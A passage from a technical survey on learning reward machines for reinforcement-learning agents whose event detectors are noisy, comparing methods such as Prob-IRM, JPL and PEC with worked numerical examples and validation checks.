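| 3, 2 | 6, 4 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | Only A |
| 3, 4 | 4, 6 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 | Only B |

(The paper sets the cost of an edge to 6. At that cost, the machine with no edges would beat or tie with the best one-edge machine in every row except the first and third, which the paper doesn't consider. A cost of 5 produces the alternation it describes.)

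The learner starts with a machine that accepts only A. Each visit to B contradicts this machine and increases the penalty for B, until the machine that accepts only B has the lowest score. Visits to A then contradict the new machine, and the learner switches back. The correct machine always scores 10, so it never replaces either of the wrong ones.

Parac and colleagues argue that endless switching is unlikely in practice. Each switch requires a larger shift in the totals, so the number of contradictory episodes needed grows exponentially. In their example, the tenth machine requires 7 new contradictory episodes, and the hundredth requires about 500 million. They also expect a trained agent to follow a narrow set of routes, which would keep the penalties stable.

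These arguments make endless switching unlikely, but they don't show that the learner will settle on the correct machine. An agent that always goes to A provides no new evidence about B. Even an agent that visits both places can leave the learner with the wrong machine. The paper's pseudocode adds every episode to the examples, not just contradictory ones. If the agent alternated strictly between A and B, starting with A, the counts would never favour B. The learner would keep the machine that accepts only A, even though that machine would be wrong in half of all episodes.

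The default budget makes this failure very unlikely, because leaving out a result that occurs in half of all successful episodes would add a penalty in the hundreds, while an edge adds about 3. The risk remains for rare variants of a task, where the penalty for leaving them out is close to the penalty for representing them. An infinite budget would remove this risk and restore ISA's guarantee, but the learner would once again have to fit every trace.

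## Estimating the detectors' errors while learning the machine

Prob-IRM leaves some traces unexplained but never corrects a label. If the coffee machines stay where they are, readings from different visits to a cell all concern the same fact, so an agent can combine them to correct its labels before learning from them. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues do this in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*. Their algorithm, Joint Perception and Learning (JPL), takes the detectors' error rates as given and infers which readings were wrong.

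### Five readings of one cell

JPL keeps a map with a probability for each proposition in each cell. After every reading, it updates the probability with Bayes' rule. The update is simplest in terms of odds. With prior probability $\pi$, sensitivity $a$ and specificity $b$, the odds of coffee after $m$ detections in $n$ readings are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{a}{1-b}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{1-a}{b}\right)^{n-m}.$$

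Suppose a fairly poor detector fires on 80% of readings in a cell with coffee and on 10% in a cell without. Each detection multiplies the odds that the cell has coffee by 8, and each reading without a detection multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, so the order of the readings doesn't matter. With two coffee machines among 108 cells, the odds start at 1 to 53. The table shows five readings of one cell.

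| Reading | Detector | Odds of coffee | Probability | Label JPL would use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | | 0.019 | 0.02 | {} |
| 1 | Fires | 0.15 | 0.13 | {} |
| 2 | Fires | 1.21 | 0.55 | {coffee} |
| 3 | Silent | 0.27 | 0.21 | {} |
| 4 | Fires | 2.15 | 0.68 | {coffee} |
| 5 | Fires | 17.2 | 0.95 | {coffee} |

The last column contains definite labels because JPL treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least 0.5.

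Verginis and colleagues found it difficult to prove from their longer version of this formula that the probabilities converge to the truth, so they plotted the probabilities for 2,000 random combinations of error rates. The proof is short with odds. In a cell with coffee, each reading from this detector multiplies the odds by about 3.9 on average (a geometric mean), and in a cell without coffee it divides them by about 3.1. For any detector, the odds move towards the truth on average as long as the detector fires at different rates in the two kinds of cell. Even a detector that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one if JPL has the correct error rates for it.

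If the error rates are unknown, Verginis and colleagues suggest using the frequencies of the readings. A detector that fires on about 80% of visits to two cells and 10% of visits to the others separates the cells into two groups. The counts alone don't show which group has the coffee, so the agent would still need to know, for example, that coffee is rare.

### Learning from a map that keeps changing

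JPL uses two copies of the map. The agent updates one copy at every step. The other stays fixed and supplies the definite labels from which JIRP learns the smallest consistent machine.

At the end of each episode, JPL compares the two maps by summing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, over all cells and propositions. If the sum reaches a threshold, JPL replaces the fixed map with a copy of the updated one and starts again, discarding the machine, the Q-functions and all the stored counterexamples.

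JPL has to discard the counterexamples because their labels came from the old map. If it stored the cells the agent visited instead of only their labels, it could relabel the old traces and keep them.

The threshold in the experiments, $10^{-5}$, is so strict that moving one probability from 50% to 50.5% is enough to cause a restart. The learner uses only the definite labels, so it may restart even when none of them has changed. Restarting only when a label changes would save work.

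### One wrong label can be enough

Until the map is accurate, there may be no machine for JIRP to find. The earlier grid has two rows and five columns, with coffee in the second cell of the top row, the office in the fourth cell of the bottom row, and obstacles in the two cells to the left of the office. Suppose the map's only error is a false obstacle directly above the office.

An agent earns a reward if it collects coffee, continues along the top row and steps down into the office. The map gives this path the labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office}. If the agent steps down one cell earlier, it walks through a real obstacle and earns nothing. Both paths have the same labels, so no reward machine can output both results.

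Other errors are harmless. Suppose the task accepts either coffee or water, and the map shows coffee in the cell that contains water. A machine that requires "coffee, then the office" still predicts every reward correctly.

A harmful error could keep JIRP searching for ever larger machines. Verginis and colleagues limit the machine to four states and the sample to 20 traces in their floor-plan experiments. If the search fails, JPL continues with the last valid machine. They also found that machines with more than seven states took unreasonably long to infer.

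### What the convergence theorem assumes

Verginis and colleagues prove that JPL almost surely converges to an optimal policy if the map's definite labels are all correct after some finite number of episodes. From then on, the proof is the same as for JIRP and requires the same impractically long episodes.

The theorem therefore assumes that the repair succeeds. Its proof also requires the restarts to stop. Correct labels alone don't guarantee this, because a probability can keep changing without crossing 0.5. The restarts do stop if every probability converges, which happens when the detectors are informative, their errors are independent and the agent keeps reading every cell.

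The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly which cell it is in, and that the true labels depend only on the cell and never change. A coffee machine that runs out would break the assumption about labels. JPL treats the cells as independent, so strong evidence for an office in one cell doesn't make an office elsewhere less likely, even on a map known to have only one office.

### Floor plans, an office and a workshop

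The largest experiment used grids made from floor plans in HouseExpo, a collection of indoor layouts. The agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. Verginis and colleagues tested JPL on 75 floor plans, with five runs on each and a limit of 500,000 training steps.

The researchers varied the detectors' error rates. In two settings, the rates came from a neural network trained on 3,000 other layouts to predict a room's type from features such as its size and number of neighbours. In two others, they drew the rates at random. The final setting used a random map that JPL never updated.

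| Source of the error rates | Steps until half the runs succeeded | Steps until three quarters succeeded | Average restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, sampled every episode | 44,400 | 95,800 | 1.6 |
| Neural network, sampled once | 48,900 | 109,600 | 2.8 |
| Random, between 0.1 and 0.9 | 40,100 | 103,000 | 3.7 |
| Random, between 0.4 and 0.5 | 45,700 | 107,800 | 6.6 |
| Random map without updates | 189,900 | 500,000 | None |

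Worse detectors caused more restarts but hardly slowed learning. The comparison with the random map understates the benefit of updating, because it leaves out 12 floor plans on which inference took too long without updates. On a harder task, which required visiting the kitchen and then the bathroom while avoiding other rooms, JPL again succeeded in all four settings with updates but never found a machine without them.

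Two other tasks gave similar results, with ten runs per setting. In a version of OfficeWorld where the agent must get coffee, then get mail, then go to the office, half the runs succeeded within 776,000 steps with perfect detectors and within 737,600 with detectors whose firing rates lay between 0.4 and 0.6. In a workshop task with five kinds of location, the figures were about 1.4 million and 1.8 million steps, respectively. Ordinary Q-learning and a deep Q-network failed on both tasks, but they received labels from a random map that never improved, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with repaired labels.

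JPL can cope with such poor detectors because the agent receives a reading for every cell at every step, not just for the cell it occupies. If a detector fires 55% of the time in a cell with coffee and 45% of the time elsewhere, it takes about 340 readings to move from even odds to 99.9% certainty about whether a cell has coffee. An OfficeWorld episode can last 2,000 steps. If the agent could read only its own cell and spread its visits evenly over the grid, 340 readings per cell would take about 37,000 steps, still far fewer than it needs to learn its policy. The noisiest coffee detector in Prob-IRM's main benchmark is much more accurate than the one in this example, with only one wrong reading in 213.

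These results depend on how the researchers simulated the errors. They drew every reading at random, using exactly the error rates assumed in JPL. They did this even in the neural-network settings, where the network supplied only the rates. A real network that mistakes a study for a bedroom would probably make the same mistake on the next visit. Verginis and colleagues leave to future work the case where readings don't match the assumed error rates.

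### Errors that stay in one place

A moderately wrong estimate of the error rates does little damage. With an assumed sensitivity of 80% and an assumed false detection rate of 10%, the map eventually shows coffee in every cell where the detector fires on more than about 42% of readings. The final map would therefore still be correct if the true sensitivity were 60%, or if the true rate of false detections were 30%.

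Repeated readings correct only errors that vary from one reading to the next. If a poster of a coffee machine triggers the detector on every visit, JPL's probability that the cell contains coffee reaches 99.8% after five readings and rises with each further reading.

Unrewarded trips from the poster to the office then contradict rewarded trips from a real coffee machine. JPL can't resolve the contradiction, because it updates the map only from detector readings, not from rewards. Restarting doesn't help, since the updated map contains the same error.

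Prob-IRM can still learn the correct machine, because it can leave the poster trips unexplained. Suppose successful and incomplete episodes each account for half of the total possible penalty, and poster trips make up 30% of the incomplete examples. The correct machine then incurs 15% of the total, while a machine that never accepts incurs 50%. But the label remains wrong, so the agent still believes it has coffee after visiting the poster. It trains on rewards computed from this belief, so it may prefer the poster to a real coffee machine if the poster is closer.

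One remedy is to include posters in the detector model. Suppose the agent knows that the grid has two coffee machines and one poster, and that the detector fires equally often at all three. After many detections in one cell, the probability that the cell has a coffee machine approaches 2/3 instead of 1. More readings can't raise it, because both explanations predict the same readings. This is an instance of Murjani and Patel's result that some data can never distinguish two models.

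If the agent knew the reward machine, it could find out at once whether the cell has coffee by attempting a delivery and checking for a reward. While it is still learning the machine, a delivery without a reward could mean either that the cell has no coffee or that the task requires something besides coffee. The agent therefore has to infer the labels and the machine together.

Such a learner could treat "this cell has no coffee" as one correction and penalize it once. That correction would explain every unrewarded trip from the poster, whereas Prob-IRM's penalty for leaving these trips unexplained grows with their share of the examples. The approach would work best when an error affects one place that the agent visits often.

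### Inferring the labels from behaviour

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) searches for the labels and the machine together. The method needs no detectors or record of rewards. It uses observations of an agent that already performs the task optimally, with some built-in randomness in its actions.

The method uses the fact that if the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For example, an expert in the cell above the office steps down if it came by way of the coffee machine, but otherwise turns back to fetch coffee. Some cell on the first route must therefore have a label that changes the machine's state.

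A SAT solver looks for a label for each cell and a set of transitions that together separate every such pair of histories. The labels it returns are only numbers, so a person would have to recognise that "label 2" means coffee. A poster wouldn't mislead this method, because the expert wouldn't treat the poster as coffee.

Different labels and machines can produce the same behaviour, so the solution may not be unique. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to $|S|u_{\max}^2$ steps contain all the relevant information, where $|S|$ is the number of cells and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For OfficeWorld with four machine states, this is $108 \times 16 = 1{,}728$ steps. There are far too many histories of that length to check, so an active version of the method queries extensions of selected trajectories instead. The researchers demonstrate this version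 on several small grids.

The method avoids noisy detectors but has another demanding requirement, that the expert's action probabilities be known exactly. In practice, someone would have to estimate them from demonstrations, and the learner would need a statistical test to decide which differences between the estimates are real. Also, an agent that learns a new task by trial and error has no expert to observe.

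### PI-GLS

PI-GLS (Probabilistic Induction with Genetic Local Search), introduced by Zhu and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, uses Bayesian inference to estimate probabilities for the uncertain labels. It turns these into symbolic data by sampling, then learns a machine with inductive logic programming, the family of methods that includes ILASP. An error-tolerant genetic local search then refines the machine by making changes to it and keeping those that improve it. The agent also receives shaping rewards based on its belief over machine states.

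These steps closely resemble Prob-IRM's, except for the genetic search. Local search may avoid the long solver times that Prob-IRM sometimes needs on noisy data, but it can stop at a machine that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. *Optimizing potential-based reward automata in partially observable reinforcement learning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, had already applied genetic local search to reward automata.

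Zhu and colleagues report that PI-GLS learned faster and withstood sensor noise better than earlier methods, and that it matched handwritten machines even under severe noise. Prob-IRM also comes close to handwritten machines on most tasks without correcting any labels, so these results don't show that label correction is responsible for PI-GLS's performance.

### What each approach must know

Prob-IRM and JPL both start from known error rates. Parac and colleagues note that their detector model stays fixed as new information arrives. A reading in a cell the agent has visited 100 times therefore counts the same as one in a new cell.

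| | JPL | Prob-IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to know about the detectors | Error rates, and a starting probability for each cell | Error rates, and how common each event is overall |
| Needs to know about the environment | The agent's exact cell; labels that never change | Nothing about where events occur |
| Needs to know about the task | The exact reward at every step | How each episode ended |
| Independent errors | Removes them through repeated readings | Leaves the affected traces unexplained |
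| Errors that persist in one place | Becomes certain of the wrong label | Can still learn the right machine, but may act on the wrong label |

The benchmark of Parac and colleagues does not include JPL, so JPL and Prob-IRM have not been compared directly. JPL would probably do better on a small fixed grid with independent errors, since it can make nearly useless detectors reliable. Prob-IRM has the advantage when events move or each episode uses a new map.

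### Why repeated visits are hard to count in continuous spaces

An agent in a grid can easily tell when it has returned to the same cell. But a robot whose position is a pair of real numbers almost never returns to exactly the same point, so it has to decide which points to treat as the same place.

Verginis and colleagues propose grouping all the points where the same propositions are true. This grouping would be ideal if the agent knew the groups, but knowing them requires the labels it is trying to estimate.

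A regular grid avoids this problem, but its squares may be too large. Suppose the robot can collect coffee in only a twentieth of a square. If readings are spread evenly over the square, the detector from the worked example fires on $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 13.5\%$ of them. This is far below the 42% needed, so JPL's probability that the square contains coffee would approach zero. Smaller squares would fix this, but each would receive fewer readings.

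In WaterWorld, the events depend on moving balls, so a map of places wouldn't help. It would make more sense to attach the probabilities to the balls, since a ball keeps its colour as it moves. The agent could then combine readings from every contact with the same ball, provided it can tell the balls apart. Treating each complete situation as a "place" isn't feasible, because the positions and velocities of the 13 balls, including the agent, make up 52 numbers, and splitting each into just two ranges gives about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ combinations.

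Where the agent can recognise a place or an object, it could also combine the two approaches. Parac and colleagues note that Prob-IRM works with any detector model that supplies a probability for each proposition, so it could use the probabilities in JPL's map without first rounding them to definite labels. The sampling would have to change, because Prob-IRM draws each step's label separately, which treats repeated visits to a cell as separate chances of finding coffee. Drawing one complete map for each sampled trace would give every visit to a cell the same label.

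## Checking whether the learned machine describes the task or the noise

A learner that tolerates errors returns a machine even when its data are very poor. Prob-IRM, for example, picks the machine with the lowest score, however high that score, and can keep switching between wrong machines. Users therefore need separate evidence that the machine describes the task before they rely on it.

### Error on held-out traces

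The simplest check is to set some episodes aside before learning and count how many of their outcomes the machine gets wrong. Repeating this with a limit of two states, then three, and so on gives a curve of error against size.

Even the correct machine has some error on noisy data. Suppose half of all episodes succeed, 10% of the recorded verdicts are wrong at random, and each held-out trace has the same labels as exactly one training trace.

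| Machine | Error on training traces | Error on held-out traces |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every trace | 50% | 50% |
| Correct machine | 10% | 10% |
| Separate branch for every training trace | 0% | 18% |

The last machine has memorized the wrong verdicts along with the right ones. It disagrees with a held-out verdict when exactly one of the memorized and held-out verdicts is wrong, which has a probability of $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$. As machines overfit the noise, their training error keeps falling below the noise rate while their held-out error rises. The best choice is usually the smallest machine after which the held-out error stops improving. If the noise rate is known, it can also be used to calculate the machine's true error from its held-out error. With 10% wrong verdicts, a held-out error of 12% means that the machine is wrong on $(0.12-0.10)/(1-0.2) = 2.5\%$ of traces.

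When the event labels are noisy, the cross-entropy error that Parac and colleagues use to trigger relearning can also be used to check a machine on held-out traces. The size of the error depends on the detectors, so it is only useful for comparing machines on the same traces. It also needs an upper limit, because a machine with no path to $u_A$ assigns success zero probability, and a single successful episode would then make the error infinite.

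Prob-IRM samples ten traces from each episode, and all ten must go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. If a poster always triggers the coffee detector, the same false label appears on both sides if both contain episodes from the same map, so it is safer to hold out whole maps. Some held-out episodes should come from random exploration, because a trained agent's traces cover little besides its preferred routes.

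Testing on traces longer than those used in training is harder and can expose a machine that fits short traces by counting irrelevant steps. Umili and Capobianco trained most of their automata on strings of up to 30 letters, validated them on strings of 60 and tested them on strings of 90. But when detectors are faulty, longer traces contain more wrong labels, so the correct machine's error rises as well.

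If two machines of different sizes have similar errors, the next question is how often they disagree with each other. Ye and colleagues estimate this by running both on $n$ independently drawn words. The estimate is within $\alpha$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\gamma$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\alpha^2}.$$

Estimating how often the machines disagree, with 95% confidence, takes 738 traces to get within five percentage points and 18,445 to get within one. The traces don't need recorded outcomes. Reading the traces on which the machines disagree shows what the extra states do. If those states respond to an event unrelated to the task, or disappear when the learner uses a different half of the data, they probably encode noise.

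### A rare branch or a detector error

Held-out error is a weak check on rare branches, since leaving out a branch that occurs in 1% of episodes raises the error by at most one percentage point. A binomial test also uses the detector's error rate.

Suppose that 14 of 500 successful episodes have no coffee label. Perhaps the detector missed the coffee, or perhaps the task has a second route to the reward, such as delivering tea. Take a detector with a sensitivity of 0.99 and independent errors. If every success required coffee and the agent visited one coffee machine per episode, the detector would miss the coffee in five episodes on average. The probability of 14 or more misses is

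$$P(X \ge 14) = \sum_{k=14}^{500} \binom{500}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{500-k} \approx 0.0006.$$

| Successes without a coffee label | Probability of at least this many misses |
|---|---|
| 8 | 13% |
| 11 | 1.3% |
| 13 | 0.19% |
| 14 | 0.06% |

A learner usually has many rare patterns to consider. Testing 40 at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms, so a common correction divides the level by 40, to 0.125%. Fourteen cases pass this stricter test and 13 do not.

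The result depends heavily on the stated error rate. If the detector missed 2% of coffees instead of 1%, the probability of 14 or more misses would be 13%. Checking the rate by hand is therefore worthwhile before accepting a new branch. A detector that always fails at one coffee machine would also produce a low probability, because its errors are not independent. Repeating the path can help rule this out, just as it helps separate a random task from a faulty detector.

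A high probability doesn't show that the pattern is noise. If the tea route were real and accounted for 1% of successes, about 2% of successes would lack a coffee label, and the chance of finding at least 14 such successes among 500 would be only about 13%. With 2,000 successes, the same test would detect the route about three quarters of the time.

Once someone has confirmed a branch, they can force the learner to include it. ILASP lets users give an example an infinite penalty, so the machine must explain it. This is safe only for traces with verified labels, because two contradictory examples with infinite penalties leave no solution.

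### When the wrong machine earns more

A learned machine's structure also needs checking against the task. The machine can be run alongside a handwritten one, searching the pairs of states for the shortest label sequence on which the two machines' rewards differ. Machines with four and six states have at most 24 pairs. If the rewards are random, only their means have to match. Without a handwritten machine, a person has to read the edges and judge whether each one makes sense.

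The agent's return can't replace this comparison. In the coffee task with all detectors noisy, Parac and colleagues got better results with a learned machine than with the correct handwritten one, because the false belief that the agent had succeeded built up more slowly and ended fewer episodes early.

With the correct machine, a false coffee report followed by a false office report is enough to end an episode. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, on a map with two coffee machines and one office, the detectors falsely report coffee about once in 213 steps and the office about once in 429. An agent that wandered for 500 steps without reaching either place would get the two false reports in this order in nearly half of all episodes. A false decoration report is even more disruptive, since a single one moves 80% of the belief to $u_R$.

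The learned machine was better at filtering the errors of these particular detectors, but that doesn't make it a better description of the task. Running both machines in a simulator with true labels would separate the two effects. If the learned machine no longer did better, the advantage came from filtering.

The paper uses the learned machine as the remedy. Another option is to keep the correct machine and rule out $u_A$ in the belief update whenever the episode continues. In the example, the two false reports leave beliefs of 0.20 in "no coffee", 0.16 in "has coffee" and 0.64 in "delivered". Because the episode continues, the agent sets the last to zero and rescales the other two to 0.56 and 0.44. It becomes less sure that it has coffee, as it should.

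### A machine that fits every trace but leaves out coffee

The second case from Parac and colleagues involves no noise. In their version of the coffee task, the agent can reach the office only after passing through the coffee location. As with ISA on such a map, the smallest machine that fits every trace has a single edge, "office", and leaves out coffee.

Held-out traces from the same map can't reveal the omission, and it doesn't affect the agent's return. It matters only when the map changes. For example, if someone opens a second door to the office, an agent using this machine will enter without coffee and expect a reward.

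Parac and colleagues note that noise can accidentally help. Suppose the coffee detector is perfect, but the office detector sometimes fires before the agent has reached the coffee. The resulting incomplete traces contradict the one-edge machine. With the default penalty budget split equally among three outcomes, these traces would justify adding the coffee edge if they made up about one in 350 incomplete examples. Noise in the coffee detector has the opposite effect. At a confidence of 0.8, about 20% of the sampled goal traces would lack coffee, which adds about 213 to the score of the correct machine.

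One proposed remedy is to add negative examples, which are traces that the candidate machine accepts but the environment can't produce. Here, {office} on its own would be a negative example, and the learner would have to add coffee to the machine to reject it. A method by Hasanbeig and colleagues generates such traces up to a chosen length and relearns the machine until none remain. The right length depends on the task and is difficult to choose. Noisy detectors also make it hard to establish which traces are impossible, since {office} can appear in the record when it didn't happen.

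Negative examples also build in an assumption about the task. If the task were just to reach the office, this map would produce exactly the same traces, and the negative example would add a coffee requirement that doesn't exist. Parac and colleagues suggest that a more general solution may need a causal model of how the events depend on each other, which they leave to future work. Moving the office, or asking the person who set the task, would show directly whether coffee is required.

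### Which machines interaction can tell apart

For regular decision processes, Murjani and Patel give an exact account of when data can't settle such a question. For a model $M$ and a history $h$ of actions and observations, let $L_M(h)$ be the probability of the observations given the actions. Two models are equivalent under a policy if $L_M(h) = L_{M'}(h)$ for every history that the policy can produce. If their prior probabilities are $w$ and $w'$, Bayes' rule gives the odds after any such history that is possible under the models as

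$$\frac{w\,L_M(h)}{w'\,L_{M'}(h)} = \frac{w}{w'}.$$

The odds therefore never change, however much data the agent collects with that policy. A learner that prefers short machines will choose the shorter one because of that preference alone.

An agent can visit every state of a model without learning whether the model is true. In one example, an agent first sees a random cue, left or right, and can then wait or run. Running shows the same cue again under the first model, but shows left or right at random under the second. Waiting shows a random result under both. An agent that always waits reaches both memory states of the first model, each with probability one half, but never learns which model is true. If it ran once and saw the opposite of the cue, it could rule out the first model.

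Their algorithm, PEC, finds such missing experiments by following both models at once. The models are equivalent under a policy exactly when they make the same predictions for every action the policy can take in every pair of states it can reach. PEC searches the reachable pairs in order of distance, so it returns the shortest experiment that could distinguish the models. It agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models tested and searched about a million pairs of states in 4.65 seconds.

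An agent that always fetches coffee before going to the office can't tell whether the task is "office" or "coffee, then office". On an open map, it can find out by taking a route to the office that avoids the coffee. If the map is known, a search over at most $108 \times 2 \times 3 = 648$ combinations of cell and machine states would find the shortest such route. If every route passes the coffee, the two machines are equivalent under every policy, so the agent can't distinguish them by exploring and someone has to change the map.

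Random exploration may be enough when the missing experiment is short. In the four main test environments, which need two to four steps, designed experiments had no clear advantage. In a corridor that required eight specific actions, five designed episodes gave average odds of about 1,000 to 1 for the correct model, while five random ones gave about 1.1 to 1. PEC compares only the two models that the user supplies, so it can't rule out a third machine that also fits the data.

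*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence result with a similar limit. In its example, visiting certain gene sites in the right order permanently changes how a patient's symptoms develop. The agent learns an automaton for that order from symptoms that can occur only before the change or only after it. The automaton almost surely converges to one that behaves like the true one in the environment, but it may respond differently to sequences that never occur there. The proof also assumes that for every wrong hypothesis, some reachable episode exposes it.

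### What changes when the labels are noisy

The result about unchanging odds still holds when labels are noisy, because it only requires both models to give the recorded data the same probability. If two models predict the same true events and the detectors work the same way under both, the models also give the recorded labels the same probabilities, so the noise can't help distinguish them.

PEC's search doesn't carry over directly because it requires the recorded history to determine the automaton's state, and a missed coffee event leaves the reward machine's true state unknown. Murjani and Patel add a tolerance for estimated probabilities, but it allows for errors in the predictions, not for an unknown state.

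If the error rates are known, models that differ can usually still be told apart, but doing so takes more data. In the cue example, suppose the agent misreads the cue 10% of the time. A run that shows the opposite of the recorded cue then counts against the first model by 5 to 1 instead of ruling it out. If the first model is true, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor takes about 19 runs on average instead of 10.

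If the error rates are unknown, the odds may never change, as in the earlier coffee and mail example. With correct labels, the first trip with only one of the two items would settle that case.
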